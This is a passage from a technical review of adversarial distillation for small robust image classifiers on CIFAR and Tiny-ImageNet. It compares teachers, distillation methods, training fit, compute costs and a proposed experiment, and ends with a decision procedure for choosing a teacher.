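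The first set of results describes the end of training. Lee and Chung report each student's robust accuracy on test images and the gap between its training and test accuracy, which add up to its robust accuracy on training images. Students of their low-entropy teacher averaged 95.7% on attacked training images and 42.5% on attacked test images, compared with 83.1% and 55.0% for students of the high-entropy teacher. The better students therefore fitted the training set about 13 points worse, as the overfitting view predicts, so "underfitting" is the wrong name for the other students' problem.

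A worse fit is not a virtue in itself, however. Among the high-entropy teacher's students, the distillation methods that fitted the training images best also did best on test images:

| Method | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 76.4% | 54.1% |
| IAD | 82.0% | 52.9% |
| RSLAD | 82.7% | 54.3% |
| AdaAD | 87.0% | 56.4% |
| IGDM | 87.4% | 57.1% |

With this teacher, the ARD student looks underfit compared with the IGDM student. The low-entropy teacher's students did not show this pattern. Fitting more images seems to help when the labels for the hardest ones don't put nearly all the probability on one class.

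The second set of numbers is for the best checkpoint, where the unexplained part of the gain appears. While searching for unlearnable images, Lee and Chung also counted the images that all ten networks got right under attack and those that all ten got wrong, separately for each training method. The table compares standard adversarial training with ARD, using the uncertain teacher `Chen2021LTD_WRN34_10`. The last column is a rough estimate of robust accuracy on training images, assuming the networks were right half the time on the remaining images.

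| Network and training | All ten right | All ten wrong | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, standard | 22,518 | 13,898 | 59% |
| MobileNetV2, ARD | 30,164 | 11,926 | 68% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 25,927 | 8,360 | 68% |
| ResNet-18, ARD | 34,007 | 10,464 | 74% |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard | 21,277 | 2,608 | 69% |
| WideResNet-34-10, ARD | 36,567 | 9,682 | 77% |

At their peaks, the students probably fitted the training images better than the networks trained on hard labels did, which is the best evidence for textbook underfitting. An uncertain teacher seems to improve training fit and test robustness together, at least up to a point. On MobileNetV2, the smallest network, the student improved on both counts. On the two larger networks, it failed on more images but became reliable on many others.

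The estimate could be off by several points, because it relies on a guess about the remaining images. The students may also have peaked later in training, after more steps at a low learning rate. The teacher was a WideResNet-34-10, so only the last pair of rows resembles a second round.

Whether a student fits better or worse than the first model may therefore depend on which checkpoint of the first model it is compared with. The student probably fits better than the peak checkpoint and worse than a later one that has memorised the training set. A paper that reported only the final figures would make overfitting look like the full explanation.

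A fair test would also report both accuracy and cross-entropy loss, because the two can rank networks differently. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 60% on every attacked training image. Its accuracy is 100% and its average loss is 0.51. Another gives the correct class 99% on nine images in ten and 10% on the tenth, which it gets wrong. Its accuracy is lower, at 90%, but so is its average loss, at 0.24. Soft labels make networks less confident, so a student can have a higher loss against the hard labels while getting more images right.

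### Whether small networks overfit

A network that never overfits would be an ideal test case, because the overfitting view predicts that it would gain nothing from a second round of training. The smallest WideResNet in the 1,000-epoch runs by Dong, Liu and Shang seems to be one, since its error on attacked test images only fell. All the networks in those runs had a depth of 28, and the smallest was narrower than the usual thin baseline.

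Rice and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion from a similar experiment. They also trained wide ResNets of many widths, and found a clear gap between the best and final robust accuracy at every width. The learning rate may explain the disagreement. Rice and colleagues lowered it in stages, and robust overfitting usually begins just after the first reduction. Dong, Liu and Shang kept it at 0.1 throughout and used no weight decay. A small network might memorise little while the learning rate is high and more once it falls. The two groups may also have used different ranges of width.

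Even if the smallest network can't overfit, it is much smaller than the networks in the second-round experiments. WideResNet-28-5, which did overfit in the same runs, has 9.1 million parameters. The count grows roughly with the square of the width, so the smallest network, at the baseline width, has about 0.4 million, far fewer than MobileNetV2's 2.3 million. ResNet-18 is small for a robust classifier, but its 11.2 million parameters put it in the same size range as WideResNet-28-5.

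MobileNetV2 probably overfits too, if it trains for long enough. In Zi and colleagues' experiments, it finished 100 epochs of standard adversarial training at 45.92% under AutoAttack. Lee and Chung (2025) trained it for longer and measured 41.54%, apparently at the end of training. They measured 40.85% for ResNet-18 in the same setup, so MobileNetV2's smaller size did not clearly protect it. The two papers' results are only loosely comparable, but a difference of more than four points is unlikely to be due to chance.

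The long runs therefore show that a small enough network can escape the late decline under some training schedules. Dong, Liu and Shang tested second rounds only on networks of about nine million parameters or more, so the runs don't show that small networks gain from a second round for some other reason. A second round for their narrowest network would take little compute. If the network gained a point or two, overfitting alone would not explain the gain.

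### Which views are compatible

The overfitting, label and confidence views can all be true at once. In each, a network can match the hard labels of some training images only by memorising them, which reduces robustness. The views differ on why the network has to memorise those images. On the label view, the label no longer fits the image once it has been attacked, while on the confidence view the label may be correct but the network can't learn the features that justify it.

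The two sides may have found the same images. Dong, Liu and Shang ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by quality. They adversarially trained ten PreActResNet-18 networks and averaged the probability that the best checkpoints assigned to each image's label. Networks trained on higher-ranked images overfitted less. Lee and Chung also used best checkpoints to find their unlearnable images. An image near the bottom of the ranking is very likely to be unlearnable too, so if either method succeeds in finding harmful images, that is not evidence against the other explanation.

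Human annotators could help separate the explanations. If people shown the attacked versions of ResNet-18's 5,217 unlearnable images mostly chose the original labels, those labels would not be wrong in any ordinary sense. If they split between two or three classes, the label view would seem much more plausible.

Textbook underfitting conflicts with the overfitting view only if both describe the same images at the same point in training. At its best checkpoint, a first model may still be underfitting many moderately difficult images while starting to memorise the hardest ones. With hard labels, it can't keep learning the moderately difficult images without also memorising the hardest. An uncertain teacher might make that possible, which would explain why the ResNet-18 students in the table above had more images that all ten got right and also more that all ten got wrong. This is a guess, but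 it fits the numbers better than either view does alone.

### An experiment that would settle most of it

The existing experiments usually change several things at once. A better one would train every network with the same loss and change only the labels:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x), t) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), t).$$

Here *t* is the label for both the clean image *x* and the attacked image *x′*. PGD would build *x′* from the hard label in every run, so that no group benefits from a different attack. With hard labels and α = 1, the formula reduces to standard adversarial training, which is the control group.

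The first round would run for 200 epochs and supply three teachers: a checkpoint from before the first drop in the learning rate, the best checkpoint and the last. A temperature for each teacher would bring the average entropy of its labels to a common level. New networks of the same architecture would then train for 200 epochs on one of five kinds of label:

- hard labels;
- the teacher's soft labels;
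- labels with the same entropy as the teacher's on each image, but with the ranking of the other classes removed;
- labels equally soft for every image, with the same average entropy;
- the teacher's soft labels, except for hard labels on the unlearnable images.

For the third kind, suppose the teacher's label is 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% frog, which has an entropy of 0.80. A label of about 84% cat, with the other 16% spread evenly over the nine remaining classes, has the same entropy but no longer shows that the image looks more like a dog than a truck. The peak should stay on the teacher's top class, so that both labels contain the same mistakes. The fifth kind needs its own control, in which an equal number of other images get hard labels.

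Earlier work covers parts of this design. Lee and Chung mixed hard labels into one teacher's predictions, which made the labels more certain without changing the order of the other classes. The third kind of label changes that order without changing the certainty. Published comparisons with evenly smoothed labels give different results for how much smoothing helps, but they did not equalise the labels' entropy, so the amount of smoothing could explain the difference.

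Several further controls matter:

- **Computing time.** A student's total includes its teacher's training, so the hard-label group should also get one 400-epoch run, with its learning-rate drops moved back in proportion. The comparison should use whichever hard-label network does best on held-out images.
- **Clean accuracy.** Training each group at several values of α would trace its trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The groups could then be compared at the same clean accuracy.
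- **Network size.** Depth-28 WideResNets from below the thin baseline up to width 10 would cover the range in which overfitting appears. A ResNet-18 would connect the results to the original experiment.
- **Chance.** With the standard deviation of 0.17 points that Maroto and colleagues measured under AutoAttack, five seeds per group would give a standard error of about 0.11 for a difference between two groups. Differences of a third of a point would stand out.

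These tests would need to measure each network's robust accuracy and loss on both training and test images, at the best and last checkpoints. They should also report the training-image results separately for learnable, unlearnable and remaining images.

If textbook underfitting is the right explanation, the students should fit the training images better than the best hard-label network at both checkpoints, and the gain should grow as the networks get smaller. The order of the classes should not matter much, because any softer target makes fitting easier.

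If the overfitting explanation is right, the order of the classes should also matter little, but final accuracy on training images should be lower and there should be no gain at the smallest widths. Raising the last checkpoint's temperature should remove much of the harm it does as a teacher, because that harm would come mainly from labels that are too certain.

If the teacher adds robustness by correcting wrong labels, its labels should produce clearly more robust students than labels with the same entropy but no meaningful class ranking, at every model width. No other explanation predicts this. The gap should be largest on CIFAR-100, where a soft label ranks many more classes.

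If the confidence view is right, those two kinds of label should do equally well, and both should beat smoothing applied equally to all images, because they put the uncertainty on the right images. Restoring hard labels on the unlearnable images should remove most of the gain, while restoring them on the same number of other images should remove little. Raising the temperature should not make the last checkpoint a good teacher, because it softens every label and can't restore the uncertainty about particular images that the model lost through memorisation.

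The full design would take hundreds of training runs, but 40 could be enough to answer the main question about labels. They would compare the first four kinds of label on a ResNet-18 and one very narrow network, using the best checkpoint as the teacher and five seeds for each combination. If each run took 41 hours, the time Goldblum and colleagues needed for a MobileNetV2 in 2019, eight graphics cards would finish in about nine days.

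## Choosing a teacher and a training plan for a small robust model

Someone running a ResNet-18 or a MobileNetV2 on a small device may have no room for a larger network but can still choose its teacher. The realistic candidates are the network's own best checkpoint, a moderately larger robust network, and a top model from a public leaderboard. On CIFAR-10, the best-supported choice is a published WideResNet whose predictions remain uncertain on difficult images. If no such model exists for the task, a second round of training with the network's own checkpoint as teacher usually adds some robustness. The choice of teacher doesn't change how much compute or memory the finished network needs.

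### Letting the teacher respond to the attack

ARD and RSLAD train the student to give the teacher's clean-image answer under every permitted change, which is more than the teacher itself manages. If an attack lowers the teacher from 70% cat to 55%, RSLAD still pulls the student towards 70%. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, removed this demand. Their method, AdaAD, searches for the change on which the two networks disagree most,

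$$x' = \arg\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}(S(z), T(z)),$$

and trains the student to match the teacher's prediction on *x′*. A student that also drops to 55% has nothing to correct. Huang and colleagues argue that a fixed target makes a network too smooth, which costs it clean accuracy.

Lee and Chung (2025) distilled 15 published teachers into a ResNet-18, and AdaAD beat RSLAD with every teacher, by an average of 1.5 points under AutoAttack. AdaAD students can also train against much larger changes to the image. With a WideResNet-34-10 teacher, Huang and colleagues raised the limit on these changes during training from 8/255 to 32/255. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual 8/255 rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, above the teacher's 51.79%, and its clean accuracy barely changed. ARD and RSLAD students fell below 40% with the same training limit, presumably because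 a fixed target makes little sense when an attacker can change an image that much.

IGDM (2025) adds a term to AdaAD that compares how much each network's output changes between the clean and the attacked image. For a small change to the image, the change in output is roughly the gradient multiplied by the image change, so matching the output changes roughly matches the gradients. Across the same 15 teachers, IGDM added another 0.4 points on average. It helped most where AdaAD did badly. With the confident teacher `Gowal2021Improving_28_10_ddpm_100m`, it raised a MobileNetV2 student from 41.95% to 44.83%.

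*MMARD* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses AdaAD's attack and adds a loss term. The term treats the hard label, the prediction on the clean image and the prediction on the attacked image as the corners of a triangle, and trains the student to match the teacher's angle at the hard label. With the TRADES WideResNet-34-10 teacher from Zi and colleagues' experiments, MMARD reached 52.50% under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 and 51.15% on MobileNetV2, about a point above RSLAD on each. Without the triangle term, ResNet-18 reached 52.05%, so more than half of its gain over RSLAD comes from what is in effect AdaAD.

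That 52.05% is hard to reconcile with Zi and colleagues' finding that RSLAD got worse when its targets were the teacher's predictions on attacked images. In AdaAD, the attack follows the teacher's gradient as well as the student's. If Zi and colleagues left the teacher out of the gradient, that might explain the difference, but this is a guess.

### The network's own checkpoint or a larger teacher

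Huang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison because they changed only the teacher. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, with each teacher's score in the heading. The ResNet-18 teacher had standard adversarial training. AKD is Maroto and colleagues' method.

| Method | ResNet-18 teacher (47.69%) | WideResNet-34-10 teacher (51.79%) | WideResNet-34-20 teacher (57.71%) |
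|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 46.61% | 48.62% | 48.07% |
| IAD | 48.20% | 48.82% | 49.85% |
| RSLAD | 49.06% | 48.45% | 48.66% |
| AKD | 48.84% | 48.37% | 49.26% |
| AdaAD | 49.61% | 50.06% | 51.37% |
| AdaAD with IAD | 50.19% | 50.74% | 52.96% |

With RSLAD, a teacher with the student's own architecture worked better than either WideResNet. With AdaAD, students scored 1.76 points higher with the largest teacher than with the smallest, and the difference was 2.77 points when AdaAD and IAD were combined. The largest teacher, a WideResNet-34-20, is `Chen2021LTD_WRN34_20`, the high-entropy teacher from Lee and Chung's later comparison, so its advantage may not come from its size.

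A ResNet-18 that Huang and colleagues trained once with TRADES reached 49.21% robust accuracy, beating four of the six second-round students. The ARD student was even less robust than its own teacher. If the first round used standard adversarial training, TRADES is therefore worth trying before a second round.

Clean accuracy is a better reason to prefer a larger teacher. It was higher with a WideResNet teacher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The AdaAD student, for example, scored 83.13% on clean images with the ResNet-18 teacher and 86.75% with the WideResNet-34-10.

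MMARD seems to depend less on the teacher than RSLAD does. Wang and colleagues compared four teachers, from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-70-16, in short runs of 50 epochs. The MMARD students' accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 47.02% to 47.76%, while the RSLAD students' ranged from 40.14% to 46.45%. The ResNet-18 teacher gave the lowest MMARD score, but only by 0.11 points.

### Making a top-ranked teacher usable

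Sometimes only one robust model exists for the dataset, so there is no choice of teacher. If that model is very confident, the usual methods can produce a worse student than TRADES would. Lee and Chung designed Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD) for this case. It multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the attacked image. If the teacher is split 60/40 between two classes, the entropy is 0.67. If it is split 99/1, the entropy is 0.056, so the image counts a twelfth as much.

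SAAD uses the AdaAD and IGDM losses and averages the student's weights late in training. A variant, SAAD-C, also trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, giving the most weight to images where the teacher is confident. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All methods use the same confident Gowal teacher except TRADES, which has no teacher.

| Training | Clean images | AutoAttack |
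|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.70% | 46.46% |
| IGDM | 85.67% | 44.76% |
| IGDM with averaged weights | 86.09% | 48.18% |
| SAAD | 83.69% | 50.35% |
| SAAD-C | 86.39% | 49.72% |

SAAD beats plain IGDM by 5.59 points, but weight averaging alone accounts for 3.42 of those points. Comparing SAAD-C with weight-averaged IGDM is fairer because their clean accuracies are close. SAAD-C leads by 1.54 points under AutoAttack.

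Even with SAAD, a confident teacher isn't a good choice. SAAD reached 50.34% with `Bartoldson2024Adversarial_WRN-94-16`, while plain RSLAD reached 52.21% with `Chen2021LTD_WRN34_10`, a teacher almost 17 points less robust. With the uncertain `Chen2021LTD_WRN34_20`, SAAD and IGDM were practically equal, at 52.69% and 52.55%. So SAAD does no harm with a good teacher, but choosing a good teacher matters more than the weighting.

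Top-ranked teachers may do less harm when there are more classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a PreActResNet-18 reached 13.33% with TRADES and 19.90% with ARD and a top-ranked WideResNet-28-10 as the teacher. SAAD raised this to 23.42%. On CIFAR-100, however, ARD with a top-ranked teacher did slightly worse than TRADES (20.84% against 22.32%), while SAAD reached 27.58%. The teachers in both experiments came from a project that trained on generated images, so some of their advantage may come from data the students never had.

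### What each plan costs

A ten-step attack needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the student, and the weight update needs one more of each. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so a step of standard adversarial training is equivalent to about 33 forward passes. The table applies the same count to the other methods, in forward passes of a ResNet-18 student, assuming the program reuses predictions where it can. A WideResNet-34-10 does about 12 times as much arithmetic per image as a ResNet-18.

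| Method | Student passes (forward, backward) | Teacher passes (forward, backward) | Cost with ResNet-18 teacher | Cost with WideResNet-34-10 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 11, 11 | none | 33 | 33 |
| TRADES | 13, 12 | none | 37 | 37 |
| ARD | 11, 11 | 1, 0 | 34 | 45 |
| RSLAD | 12, 12 | 1, 0 | 37 | 48 |
| AdaAD | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 64 | 405 |
| IGDM or MMARD | 12, 12 | 12, 10 | 68 | 420 |
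| SAAD | 12, 12 | 2, 1 | 40 | 84 |

With a teacher of the student's size, a training step of RSLAD takes the same compute as one of TRADES. A WideResNet-34-10 teacher adds only about a third to the compute, because RSLAD runs it once per batch, on the clean images. AdaAD runs the teacher forwards and backwards at every step of the attack. SAAD avoids this by computing the gradient of the teacher's score for the correct class once, on the clean image, and using it to estimate how that score changes during the attack.

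Lee and Chung's measured speeds follow a similar pattern. On one graphics card, 200 epochs would take about 18 hours with RSLAD, 41 with SAAD and 163 with AdaAD. SAAD and AdaAD also needed about 26 gigabytes of memory, compared with less than 5 for RSLAD.

The total compute for a plan also depends on the schedule and on who trains the teacher. The next table is based on 100 epochs of TRADES for any teacher trained in-house and 300 epochs for the student, as in Zi and colleagues' original experiment. One round of TRADES on the ResNet-18 counts as 1 unit of compute.

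| Plan for a ResNet-18 | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| One round of TRADES, 100 epochs | 1 |
| Second round with RSLAD | 4 |
| Second round with AdaAD | 6 |
| Downloaded WideResNet-34-10, RSLAD | 4 |
| WideResNet-34-10 trained in-house, RSLAD | 16 |
| Downloaded WideResNet-34-10, AdaAD | 33 |
| Downloaded WideResNet-94-16, SAAD | 34 |

The student's long schedule accounts for three quarters of the computation in the RSLAD second round. Two rounds of equal length would take only twice the computation of one. Training a large teacher from scratch makes sense mainly if several small networks will share it. Using a downloaded teacher takes no more computation than a second round, as long as the student trains with RSLAD. Lee and Chung gained about one more point by switching to AdaAD with `Chen2021LTD_WRN34_10`, but this took roughly eight times the computation.

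### Cheaper teachers for a second round

Maroto and colleagues looked for ways to get more from teachers with the same architecture as the student. They found that a ResNet-18 teacher works best when training stops at epoch 30 of 50, which also cuts the teacher's training compute by 40%. They then tried teachers trained with a single-step attack. They estimate that this takes twice as much compute as ordinary training, whereas training with seven-step PGD takes eight times as much. Four single-step teachers therefore take about as much compute as one seven-step teacher. In this table, all students are ResNet-18 networks trained against seven-step PGD, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

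| Teachers | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.22% | 46.99% | 56.91% | 19.67% |
| One, single-step | 83.80% | 47.05% | 58.38% | 23.44% |
| Four, single-step | 84.05% | 47.51% | 58.79% | 24.64% |
| One, seven-step | 82.70% | 47.66% | 56.87% | 24.61% |
| Four, seven-step | 82.96% | 47.96% | 58.34% | 24.93% |

Averaging four low-compute teachers gave about the same robustness as one high-compute teacher, with 1.35 points more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.92 more on CIFAR-100. The benefit probably comes from better labels, because averaging did not make the teachers more robust. The average of four seven-step networks scored 52.74% under seven-step PGD, slightly below the 53.56% of a single one. Using four high-compute teachers added only 0.3 points over using one on either dataset, which hardly justifies training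 three more.

A teacher trained against smaller changes can also help. On CIFAR-100, a student whose teacher was trained with a limit of 2/255 reached 62.09% clean and 22.12% robust accuracy, both higher than without a teacher. On CIFAR-10, the same approach raised clean accuracy by about two points but lowered robust accuracy by almost a point.

Most students did best when their training labels combined the teacher's predictions with some of the hard label. The most robust ResNet-18 students trained on labels that were 75% teacher and 25% hard label. For the WideResNet-28, using 80% teacher instead of 100% raised robust accuracy by 0.68 points. These proportions came from a search, and calibrating the labels on held-out images is a more systematic way to choose the proportions.

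### Uneven classes, certificates and two teachers

A second round can also correct for class imbalance in the training data. *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2025) uses a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 50 times as many images as its smallest. Standard adversarial training on this data gives only 1.0% accuracy on the smallest class under 20-step PGD. Cho and colleagues first train a teacher with the same architecture as the student for 30 epochs on a balanced set, which repeats images from small classes and leaves out images from large ones. They then train the student for 100 epochs on all the data, with one loss term that compensates for class size and another that trains it to match the teacher.

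The ResNet-18 reached 36.9% on the smallest class under the same attack, compared with 22.0% for a method that uses only the compensating loss. Accuracy on all classes under AutoAttack rose from 32.27% to 34.32%. The student could learn from the teacher because the teacher's training data, though it contained no new images, had different class proportions.

Other work uses a second round to obtain proofs of robustness. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which a program can prove that no permitted change alters the answer. Adversarially trained networks are usually too complicated for such proofs. One remedy is to pass the whole range of permitted pixel values through each layer of the network and train on the worst class scores that could result. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) combines this worst-case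 loss with ARD's distillation term. Its teacher and student have the same seven-layer architecture.

An earlier method, MTL-IBP, used almost the same combination with hard labels, which makes it a good baseline. On CIFAR-10, the teacher's labels raised certified accuracy from 64.41% to 65.08% at a limit of 2/255 and from 35.41% to 35.84% at 8/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, at 1/255, certified accuracy again rose by about half a point, but clean accuracy rose by four points.

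A second round doesn't always help, so it's worth keeping the first model. Melis and colleagues also ran the second round without the worst-case loss. At 2/255, the student gained 1.21 points over its teacher under AutoAttack with ARD's distillation term and 0.91 with RSLAD's. At the usual 8/255, it lost 0.84 points with ARD's term and 0.10 with RSLAD's.

In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) train a student on soft labels from two teachers, an ordinary network for clean images and a robust one for attacked images. The student also learns to match the teachers' internal features. This raised a PreActResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.25% with a single robust teacher to 84.02%, and barely changed its accuracy under AutoAttack. The clean-accuracy gain shrinks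 to 0.40 points when the one-teacher method also uses its best settings. Takahashi and colleagues found that the one-teacher method worked best for the smallest students, whose robustness fell faster when they learned from two different teachers.

### Larger images and language models

The distillation experiments behind this advice stop at Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are 64 pixels square, so applying it to full-size photographs is extrapolation. On ImageNet, a longer first round may be the better first step, because Gowal and colleagues' ResNet-152 gained more than four points there when they doubled its training time. The evidence applies even less directly to language models, where an attacker typically changes words instead of slightly altering pixel values.

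### A decision procedure

For a small image classifier with a fixed architecture, the evidence supports the following order of work:

1. Set aside some training images for choosing checkpoints and settings. Train the network with TRADES and save its best checkpoint, which serves as both the baseline and a possible teacher.
2. Look for published robust models trained for the same task and the same attack limit. Compare their entropy on the training images that the first-round network gets wrong under attack, and prefer the more uncertain candidates, even if they rank lower on the leaderboard.
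3. If an uncertain teacher is available, train the student with RSLAD. Try AdaAD only if another point of robustness is worth several times the computation.
4. If the only public teacher is very confident, use SAAD-C or ignore that teacher.
5. If there is no suitable public teacher, run a second round with the network's own best checkpoint. Don't train a large teacher for one small student.
6. Compare the student with a longer run of TRADES at a similar clean accuracy, using AutoAttack on held-out images. Keep the student only if it wins by more than repeated runs normally vary.
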